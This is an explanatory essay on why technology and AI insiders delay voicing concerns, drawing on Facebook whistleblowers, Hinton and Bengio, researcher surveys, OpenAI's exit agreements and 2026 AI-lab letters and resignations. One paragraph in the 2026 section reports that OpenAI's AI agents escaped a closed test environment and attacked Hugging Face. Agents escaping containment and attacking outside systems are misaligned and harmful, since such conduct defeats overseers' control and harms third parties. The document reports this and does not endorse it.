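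The longer-term effects are harder to trace. State attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states. But states can compel a company to hand over documents, so they did not depend on Haugen's. Insiders still mattered to the case. Just before the trial, the judge refused to exclude a Meta whistleblower and called Meta's request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

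California also passed a law against addictive feeds for minors. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the law in court, says it passed after whistleblower reports and company leaks. The link is plausible, but EPIC is an interested party. The employees' documents probably had more effect than the founders' regret, but Haugen also had lawyers, publicists and a newspaper that spent months preparing the story. Zhang had less of that support and got much less attention for evidence that was just as specific.

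### What late regret is worth

Farrell's complaint about repentant technology executives is partly about how little they lose by speaking out. Parker kept his fortune, and the only consequence he mentioned was a joke that Zuckerberg might block his account. Wynn-Williams says she fears bankruptcy. If the public gives both the same moral credit, it rewards people for waiting to speak. Farrell also argued that audiences and funders have limited attention, and that executives who come back to criticise the industry draw that attention away from people who opposed its practices all along.

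This criticism fits Harris less well than it fits some others. Farrell included him among the returning insiders, but he had raised his objections in 2013, while he still worked at Google. She also wrote that she was glad he was doing his work, so she was objecting to who gets the platform, not to everything such people say.

A late statement can still be informative when the speaker knows something others don't. Outsiders could already see that Facebook held people's attention, but they could only guess whether its founders had meant to exploit a weakness. Parker was well placed to know, and he implicated himself. Intent can matter a great deal, as it did when the FDA had to show what tobacco companies intended nicotine to do. Shaming everyone who speaks late could also discourage others from speaking at all, since a rich former executive can comfortably stay silent.

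Statements that carry little risk for the speaker are easy to withdraw, as Palihapitiya showed within days. Parker's account was unsworn, vague about dates and partly about products launched after he left, so it is a reason to look for records from the time but can't replace them. It also came too late to affect the decisions he described, whereas Zhang reported the fake accounts in Honduras while they were still running and Facebook could act on them.

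## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the views of senior AI researchers

Sean Parker's account of Facebook's early days is hard to check because nobody interviewed him about its dangers at the time. Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's earlier views are easier to check because journalists were asking both men about dangerous AI years before either was alarmed. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began warning that the technology could destroy humanity, and LeCun told them they were wrong.

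### What Hinton said while he worked for Google

In 2015, two years after joining Google, Hinton spoke at a Royal Society conference in London. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), an article in The New Yorker, reports his conversation afterwards with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Hinton expected such machines "no sooner than 2070" and thought governments would use them to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He then told the magazine's reporter, who had been listening, that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

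Eight years before he left Google, Hinton had accepted a central step in the argument for AI risk and said so to a journalist, but he thought the problem was more than half a century away.

Hinton sounded calmer in a formal interview with Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*. He said nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats to human existence than AI, and that people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems". He thought it would probably take between 10 and 100 years for a machine to hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. But he also called for international controls on autonomous weapons and worried about the manipulation of voters, so working for Google did not stop him from discussing some dangers of AI.

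### What changed his mind

Hinton gave his fullest explanation in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Towards the end of his time at Google, he was trying to run language models on analog hardware, which would use less energy. Analog devices differ slightly from one another, as brains do, so one device can't simply copy what another has learned. But thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then average their connection strengths, so every copy learns what the others did. Hinton concluded that digital systems were billions of times better than people at sharing information.

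Hinton was also influenced by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding. He said that these two realisations and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave him "a eureka month or two".

Google announced PaLM in April 2022, and Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that his view had changed the year before. So his concern that the danger was close probably formed between spring 2022 and the first weeks of 2023.

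Hinton first voiced his concern in public before he left Google. In a CBS interview published on 25 March 2023, he said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. He called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He was blunter after he resigned. In early May, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that machines would soon be much more intelligent than people, and asking, "How do we survive that?" He had waited about a year at most, and possibly only two or three months, before voicing his concern publicly.

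### Why he left, and what he said about Google

Hinton's explanation for leaving Google has shifted. The New York Times reported that he had quit so that he could speak freely, and that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until then. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he said he had left to "blow the whistle". Brown, writing for MIT's business school soon after Hinton resigned, reported that he had also left partly because of his age. By 2025 Hinton was calling age the main reason, saying that he had been 75, had wanted to retire and had been making more mistakes when he programmed. He had chosen the precise date so that he could talk freely at an MIT conference. Brown's report suggests that he didn't invent this less heroic explanation later.

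Hinton had no misconduct to reveal. He told the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until 2022, but that competition from Microsoft was now pushing it into a race. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that he then objected to the suggestion that he had left to criticise the company, and wrote that it "has acted very responsibly". In 2025 he still praised Google for not releasing its early chatbots, though he thought it might have been protecting its reputation.

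Hinton said Google encouraged him to stay and let him work on whatever he liked in AI safety. But he also said that at a big company "you kind of censor yourself", because it feels wrong to damage your employer even if you could get away with it. Hirschman would have called this loyalty. A law against retaliation would not have stopped Hinton from censoring himself, because he was not afraid of being punished.

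### Hinton and the five explanations

The strong claim is right that Hinton held something back while he was employed. He has said that being old and unemployed lets him say what he likes. But he held back for only months, and money can't explain why he spoke out when he did. He had joined Google to earn several million dollars for a son with learning difficulties, and Google paid $44 million for the start-up he owned with two students, so he was probably financially secure for most of his ten years there.

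Evidence that arrived late in his career is a much better explanation for when Hinton spoke out. He changed his estimate of when the danger would arrive after he saw new systems, and he went public soon afterwards. Leaving Google can't have changed his view, because he gave the CBS interview before he left.

Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out. In 2015 Hinton admitted both the danger and his reason for ignoring it, rather than arguing the danger away. But his forecast of 2070 was convenient for someone who wanted to keep working. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he had always thought superintelligence was far off and "we could worry about it later", and that he wished he had been concerned sooner.

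### Bengio's change of mind

Ford noted in 2018 that Bengio, a professor in Montreal, was the only leading figure in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) who had stayed entirely in universities. If jobs and shares were all that kept insiders quiet, Bengio should have been among the first to warn about AI.

He told Ford that he was "not concerned" about superintelligent AI. He thought such scenarios were incompatible with how people were building AI, called them "science fiction as far as I'm concerned", and worried that they distracted from more pressing problems. He had already campaigned against killer robots and was worried about AI in political advertising. He was willing to criticise uses of AI, including profitable ones, but rejected the idea that the research itself might end in catastrophe.

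In the spring of 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Matuschak quotes him as saying in April that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. In August he told TIME that he had reacted viscerally to ChatGPT, and the magazine reported that he had needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

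Bengio became harsher over time in explaining why he had overlooked AI's risks. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore how others might use his research. He had ignored it because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He also thought he had paid too little attention to the chance of losing control of AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) described this as motivated reasoning. He wrote that he had minimised colleagues' arguments and believed "what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would prevent it. When ChatGPT appeared, "the cognitive dissonance became too much".

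### How far to trust these recollections

Ford's 2018 interviews with Hinton and Bengio confirm the basic story, since both men were publicly unworried about superintelligence four years before ChatGPT. The interviews don't establish what either man thought in private. Hinton was more pessimistic in conversation at a conference in 2015 than in his formal interview with Ford, so published interviews may understate how worried researchers are.

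Bengio's explanation of his own motives is less certain than his dates, because motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it. He can remember dismissing his colleagues' arguments, but he has to infer that he did so because he loved his work. The reason he gave in 2018 was scientific, and it was defensible given the systems of the time.

Bengio also wrote the letter to persuade people who put safety first to leave frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and he told his readers that it needed people like them. By confessing to motivated reasoning, he invites them to suspect it in themselves. Still, the admission is embarrassing for a famous scientist, and he had already said in 2023 that it was psychologically hard to see his life's work as harmful.

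Motivated reasoning probably did delay his concern, because by his own account he had heard his colleagues' arguments long before he acted on them. But in 2022 he had as much at stake as before, as a professor with the same reputation and research to defend, and it took striking new evidence to change his mind. His case also suggests that people can have a strong motive not to see a danger even when no employer is paying them to ignore it. Sandy Weill, who defended the Citigroup model long after he left, may have had a similar motive.

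### Earlier warnings and senior sceptics

Hinton said in his 2025 podcast interview that others had recognised the danger 20 years earlier, but he had recognised it only in the last few years. Some who warned before him were much younger. Paul Christiano was still a doctoral student in 2016 when he co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with researchers from Google and OpenAI. The paper dealt with accidents in machine learning systems and did not predict extinction. He has since called superintelligent AI the single most likely reason he will die, a remark Matuschak also quotes.

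Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the standard AI textbook, was already prominent when he was warning colleagues about AI in 2015. He liked to tell other researchers about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard, a much less eminent physicist, read the remark in the newspapers the next day and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When Szilard came to discuss the idea, Rutherford threw him out.

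Bengio's admission that he minimised his colleagues' arguments partly supports the explanation that junior researchers spoke up but weren't heard. But in 2018 he was also unmoved when Ford raised the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so the speakers' obscurity can't be the whole reason warnings went unheeded.

Other senior researchers had little to lose by voicing concerns but weren't worried. In 2015 Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told The New Yorker that discussing such concerns was ridiculous because AI was "eons away".

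LeCun, the best-known sceptic, was chief AI scientist at Meta when Hinton resigned. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he predicted "a new renaissance for humanity" and rejected the idea that machines would dominate people just because they were smarter. Business Insider reported that he later argued "fear-mongering campaigns" would leave a few companies in control of AI. Bengio replied that LeCun was too dismissive of the risks, but that they agreed human-level AI was plausible within a few years to a few decades.

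By 2023, Hinton and LeCun disagreed mainly about control. Hinton, who once supervised LeCun, says LeCun thinks people will always stay in charge because they will build the machines to be obedient. Hinton thinks nobody yet knows how to build them that way.

Having a corporate employer doesn't predict what Hinton, Bengio and LeCun believed. LeCun was working for a company that was investing heavily in AI, which could have biased him, but Hinton became worried while Google was paying him, and Bengio was unworried for years on a professor's salary.

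| Researcher | Position when warning publicly | Concern formed | Internal voice | First public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Google vice-president, 75 | 2022 to early 2023 | Discussed safety work with Google, date unknown | CBS interview, March 2023 |
| Bengio | University professor, 59 | Winter 2022–23 | No employer to tell | Open letter, spring 2023 |
| Russell | University professor | By 2015 | No employer to tell | By 2015 |

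### Surveys of AI researchers

The views of a few famous researchers don't show what senior researchers in general believe. The largest survey on the question is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). In 2023, Grace and colleagues invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those contacted. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher estimates than the typical respondent.

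Grace and colleagues split the extinction estimates by workplace, by the region where respondents had studied and by how much they had thought about the question. They did not split them by rank, citations or years in the field, and no other published survey seems to either, so survey data can't currently show whether senior AI researchers are more worried than junior ones.

Comparing researchers by workplace still helps test the strong claim. If money makes people hide their concern or talk themselves out of it, researchers in industry should give lower estimates than academics, but both groups gave a median of 5%. On a separate question about the overall effects of machines that could outperform people at every task, industry researchers gave slightly higher odds of a good result, but both groups put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5%. This is only weak evidence against a large effect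 of corporate pay, because the careers of academics in the field also depend on AI, as Bengio's did, and "industry" includes many people who have never worked at a frontier lab.

How much researchers had thought about the question mattered more. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought about it little gave 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, similarly found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may seek the arguments out. Either could make senior researchers look more concerned if they have had more time to think.

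The typical researcher was giving such estimates before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. A survey in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, also found a median of 5%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The median was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. About 17% of those invited replied. Many researchers already thought catastrophe was possible and would say so when asked, but a 5% estimate is not the same as alarm, and few of them were campaigning about it.

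Low response rates could distort all these numbers, since people interested in the risk may be more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests how much this can matter. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, about three times the researchers' mean. They were not a sample of AI researchers, they answered a slightly different question, and AI had advanced in the meantime, so self-selection explains only part of the difference.

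### Samuel Marks on seniority inside the labs

In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded publicly to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said he was writing in a personal capacity.

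Marks gave no numbers and did not say what he meant by "senior" or how many companies he had in mind. He presumably knows Anthropic best. Nolan notes that it has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so it may attract and promote people who are already worried. Marks also knew only what colleagues were willing to tell him, and junior staff may have been just as concerned but more careful about saying so. He had signed a letter supporting a slowdown and wanted readers to take the danger seriously, which gave him a reason to stress how worried the leaders were.

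Evan Hubinger, one of those senior colleagues and the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is twice the median in the 2023 survey, which set no time limit.

If Marks is right, his observation is some evidence against the idea that money blinds people to the risk, because senior employees usually own the most shares. It fits better with the explanation that higher rank gives people more information, as it seems to have done for the executives in Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases. Finding out whether he is right would require an anonymous survey of lab employees, broken down by rank and shareholding.

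## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

A change in OpenAI's exit agreements offers a rough test of whether money keeps former employees quiet. Until May 2024, the company told departing employees to promise never to criticise it or lose shares that were often worth millions of dollars. It then dropped the threat and released most signers from the promise. If the money had been keeping them quiet, some of them should have spoken soon afterwards.

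### How the agreements worked

OpenAI was then a profit-making company controlled by a non-profit, so it paid staff in profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. Employees treated the units as shares, and the units vested in much the same way. Under a schedule common at technology companies, a new employee earns no shares during the first year, a quarter of the promised shares at the end of it, and the rest monthly over the next three years. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, a podcast interview with the Vox journalist who exposed the agreements, McKenzie explained that people in the industry think of vested shares almost as salary already in the bank.

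But to sell their units, employees had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company finds investors who will buy from staff at a set price. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that OpenAI had held three rounds, in mid-2021, in spring 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. The company had no plans to list on a stock exchange, so these sales were the only realistic way to turn units into cash.

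When someone left, OpenAI sent them a contract called a general release. According to Piper, it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed, so they couldn't explain their silence. If they refused to sign, OpenAI said it would cancel their vested units. They could also lose the units if they signed and later broke the terms, according to a passage from Piper's first story quoted by Futurism. Vox found that in two cases the papers expired after seven days.

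OpenAI could also put pressure on departing employees without cancelling their units. The exit papers told people who didn't sign that they would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", which would have left them with units they couldn't sell. Even those who signed had to comply with company policies "as determined by OpenAI". In at least two tender events, former employees could sell only up to $2 million of units each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

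Another clause let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This worried people because they had told the tax authorities that the fair market value was zero each time they received units. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units or forced anyone to sell them for nothing.

Companies often offer severance pay in return for silence, as Facebook did with Sophie Zhang and Sarah Wynn-Williams. Piper thought many departing OpenAI employees would have turned down severance, since they could easily find other well-paid work. They felt very differently about losing millions of dollars they had already earned.

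The threat probably weighed most on younger staff. McKenzie made this point about stock options, which some employees must pay to keep when they leave. A veteran who has already made money at another company can pay $150,000, but a recent graduate usually can't. Likewise, an older researcher with savings could have refused OpenAI's terms more easily than a colleague whose only wealth was in units.

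### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo, the first person publicly known to have refused, did not have that cushion. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress, after working at an AI safety organisation. He was 31 in June 2024, according to a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald. By then he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

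In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". He says Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and told his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his vested units were worth about $1.7 million, a little less than the figure in AIWI's case study. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, he estimated that the units made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He confirmed to another user that this meant the family would keep $15 for every $85 it gave up, and added that they were doing fine. On those figures, refusing to sign would have left them with about $300,000.

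Kokotajlo said he refused because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". So he was prepared to give up most of his money before he had decided to disclose anything in particular. The confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still restricted what he could reveal about the company's work.

Kokotajlo kept his units because OpenAI promised in May 2024 not to cancel anyone's, whether or not they had signed, but he didn't know it would do that when he refused to sign. His delay was also short, since he complained to Altman in 2023 and was publicly giving his reasons for leaving by the following spring. The strong claim is wrong about him, though it may still be right about the colleagues who signed.

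### The reversal in May 2024

Vox published Piper's first story on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May, Vox published company documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that tied former employees' units to these terms. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this as a sign that Altman did know. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature is weaker evidence than the article suggests, but it makes his denial harder to believe.

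The documents existed partly because some departing employees had been careful. Piper said that when OpenAI suggested discussing objections by phone, a few insisted on email, which gave them a written record of the company's threats.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual agreement the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg therefore reported that the release covered most, but not all, former staff.

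The letter didn't settle who could take part in future sales. In late May a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from the sales, and in June he told CNBC that he had received no answer. OpenAI changed its rules later that month, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Former staff would have the same sales limit as current staff, people who had joined competitors could take part, and OpenAI would not enforce the buy-back clause.

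OpenAI still gave current employees priority if too many people wanted to sell. In a sale that December, every eligible current employee could sell $10 million of shares, but former employees were guaranteed only $2 million, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024).

### Who spoke after the release

William Saunders, a research engineer on OpenAI's long-term safety team, is the best example of someone whose behaviour changed. He resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. In June, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, he told the New York Times that he had not signed up for an attitude of "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens".

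Gretchen Krueger, who resigned on 14 May, also publicly criticised OpenAI that month for failing to take responsibility for its decisions. On 4 June, five former employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, signed an open letter about the industry.

Others took much longer to speak out. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left after OpenAI had dropped the terms, criticised the labs' race to build more powerful AI in January 2025. That April, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of betraying its non-profit mission, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, also gave a declaration about what Altman knew about the exit agreements. Later that month, nine former employees signed a letter asking two state attorneys general to intervene in the company's restructuring, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open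 letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025).

The first critics talked mostly about safety and the exit terms, while those of April 2025 talked mostly about OpenAI's legal structure. This later concern was new for many of them because the restructuring plan was recent, so the eleven months since their release from the exit agreements should not be counted as time they spent withholding it.

| Person | Position when first speaking outside | Concern formed | Internal voice | First disclosure outside |
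|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Former forecaster, 31 | By 2023 | Told Altman, 2023 | Online posts, spring 2024 |
| Saunders | Former research engineer | Unknown | Unknown | Press and open letter, June 2024 |
| Leike | Departing head of safety team | Well before May 2024 | Disputes with leadership | Online posts, May 2024 |
| Sutskever | Former chief scientist | By 2023 | Voted to dismiss Altman, November 2023 | None by January 2025 |

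Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever jointly led the long-term safety team and resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike immediately wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", days before OpenAI released any former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Sutskever, a co-founder, had far more standing than Saunders or Kokotajlo, but by January 2025 he had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety (Nolan, 2025). He may have been bound by a mutual non-disparagement agreement, or may have disagreed less with the company than people assumed.

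There is no public count of how many people OpenAI released, so the proportion who stayed silent is unknown. The closest figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) that a group of about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI had shrunk to about 16 by that August. Even if all five named signatories from OpenAI had belonged to this group, about nine of those who left had not signed under their own names. Some may have had nothing to add. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up", which suggests that others were tired of the argument.

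### What else changed that month

Other events at the time weaken this natural experiment. In May 2024 Leike and Sutskever, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI was also in a public dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson over a chatbot voice that resembled hers. Reporters were looking for former employees to interview, and the New York Times reported that Leike's and Sutskever's departures had spurred others to speak. Saunders might have talked that June even if Piper had never found the agreements.

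Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised Frances Haugen, represented the group behind the open letter for free. In 2025 he filed the former employees' request in the Musk case.

Money may also have affected when former employees spoke. The third tender offer ended in March 2024, two months before the release, so some of them may have just sold up to $2 million of units. They would then have had both permission to speak and enough savings to do so safely. The same problem applies to people who spoke in early 2025, after the December 2024 sale. Separating the effect of the release from the effect of the money would require knowing who sold, how much and when, which OpenAI has not published.

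The release was also incomplete. It lifted the ban on criticism but left the confidentiality terms in place, so people could call OpenAI reckless more freely than they could share evidence of it. Not everyone trusted the release, and HR Grapevine (2025) reported that staff still remembered the threat to their units eighteen months later. Former employees who hold units also lose money if criticism lowers the company's value. One researcher who left to start a company told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to them.

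The agreements probably delayed some criticism. Saunders's change from "no comment" to an interview is hard to explain otherwise, even allowing for the press attention. But after OpenAI released former employees from the agreements, a modest number of critics spoke out over a year, rather than dozens who had been waiting for permission. Either most former employees were less worried than the critics, or other things also kept them quiet.

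### The "Right to Warn" letter

In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to share what they know. Thirteen people signed the letter.

| Employer | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
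|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation. The release protected people who had already left, but it did not stop OpenAI from dismissing current employees. Two former employees also stayed anonymous, even though the company had promised twelve days earlier not to cancel their vested units. Neel Nanda did sign under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, but most of the controversy at the time was about OpenAI.

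Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which brought it publicity. They had little to lose, but its organisers were much less well known and had only recently left OpenAI.

The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- **No bans on criticism.** Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
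- **Anonymous reporting.** Employees should be able to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, through a process whose anonymity they can verify.
- **Open criticism.** Current and former employees should be free to discuss risks with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- **No retaliation as a last resort.** Companies should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

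The fourth demand is the most radical, because it would excuse people for breaking a confidentiality agreement. But the signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. A company could therefore greatly reduce the risk of public disclosures by meeting the second demand.

The letter described no specific incident, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked what the signatories were leaving out. Kokotajlo did give the New York Times one example, saying that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied this. The confidentiality terms could explain why there were so few examples. The signatories may also have had few incidents to report because their main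 worry was about systems that did not exist yet.

Several of them had worried about AI for years. The New York Times noted that some had ties to effective altruism, a movement now concerned with preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival. So they are probably not typical of OpenAI's workforce. Seven months earlier, nearly all of its employees had threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and Platformer pointed out that his return also protected the value of their units.

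OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to a CNBC report on Newsio (2024), it also pointed to an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and company leaders. A hotline run by the company falls well short of the second demand, for a route to regulators and independent experts. OpenAI had partly met the first demand before the letter appeared, and it went further towards meeting it when it changed its share-sale rules later in June.

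In its June 2024 replies, OpenAI did not agree to the letter's fourth demand. Lawmakers have since added some protections for AI whistleblowers, and far more lab employees signed a letter in July 2026 than signed the 2024 one. But after OpenAI fired safety researchers that autumn, Nolan concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that the labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

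## AI lab employees in 2026: a mass letter, resignations and dismissals

The four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter on AI risk did so anonymously. In July 2026 the company's chief scientist and its chief research officer signed a new letter under their names, along with hundreds of colleagues.

That month, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The attack made the danger much less hypothetical and helps explain most of what lab employees said and did over the next four months.

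### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, with AI systems designing their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. The signatories therefore want the US government to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

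The letter asks for the option to slow down later. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It also makes no demands of the signatories' employers, whereas the 2024 letter made four.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July. Its website later listed 1,171, and by 9 September Nolan put the count at more than 1,300. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. That is roughly three in ten, and almost a hundred times the number of current OpenAI employees who signed in 2024.

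The 20 names at the top of the list include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders. Eight of the 20 work at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and one at a smaller lab, Thinking Machines. At least 14 are founders, executives or heads of research. But the website evidently puts well-known people first, so these 20 can't show whether senior staff were more likely to sign. Some people further down the list have the title "member of technical staff", which labs give to ordinary researchers and engineers.

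All 20 gave their names, and the statement doesn't mention signing anonymously.

### What a signature shows when the employer approves

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter the day it came out. Their employees who signed it were publicly agreeing with their employers, unlike Victor DeNoble, who defied Philip Morris's lawyers. Some people may have signed because their managers or immediate colleagues had.

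The request also suited the companies. A lab that wants to slow down without losing to its rivals needs a way to make everyone slow down together, and the signers asked the government to help create one. An employee could have signed out of fear of extinction or out of a mild preference for orderly competition, and the signature alone would not show which.

Most signatories had added their names by the day the endorsements became public, so they may not have known that their employer would formally approve. But with so many executives on the list, few can have expected punishment.

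The personal comments on the letter's website are more informative than the signatures. There were 76 comments when the letter had 1,171 signatures, and several went well beyond the letter. Leo Gao, a member of technical staff at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more tactical reason for signing, which was that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. Signing was safe, but that doesn't matter for this purpose, because the aim was for people to learn how many others agreed with them.

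Hundreds of people who still had jobs to lose, and who didn't need to be old, retired or famous, publicly signed their names to a worry about losing control of AI. Because signing was unlikely to get them into trouble, the letter can't show that any of them overcame a fear of speaking. This fits the part of the strong claim that says insiders respond to what they might lose, but it suggests that the employer's attitude can matter as much as the insider's career stage.

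### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, was much harsher in a 7 September post on X announcing his resignation. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

Coxon had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but had trapped themselves in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful.

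He worried that Anthropic would have to compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen it do so. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He added that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people at the company justify pressing on. "Whistleblower" fits him only loosely, because he didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct and, like Geoffrey Hinton, was warning about where a lawful technology was heading.

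The financial details make Coxon an unusually good test of the strong claim. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left two months before that. The company was also preparing to go public at a value that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. If he had been waiting until his money was safe, he would have stayed until November.

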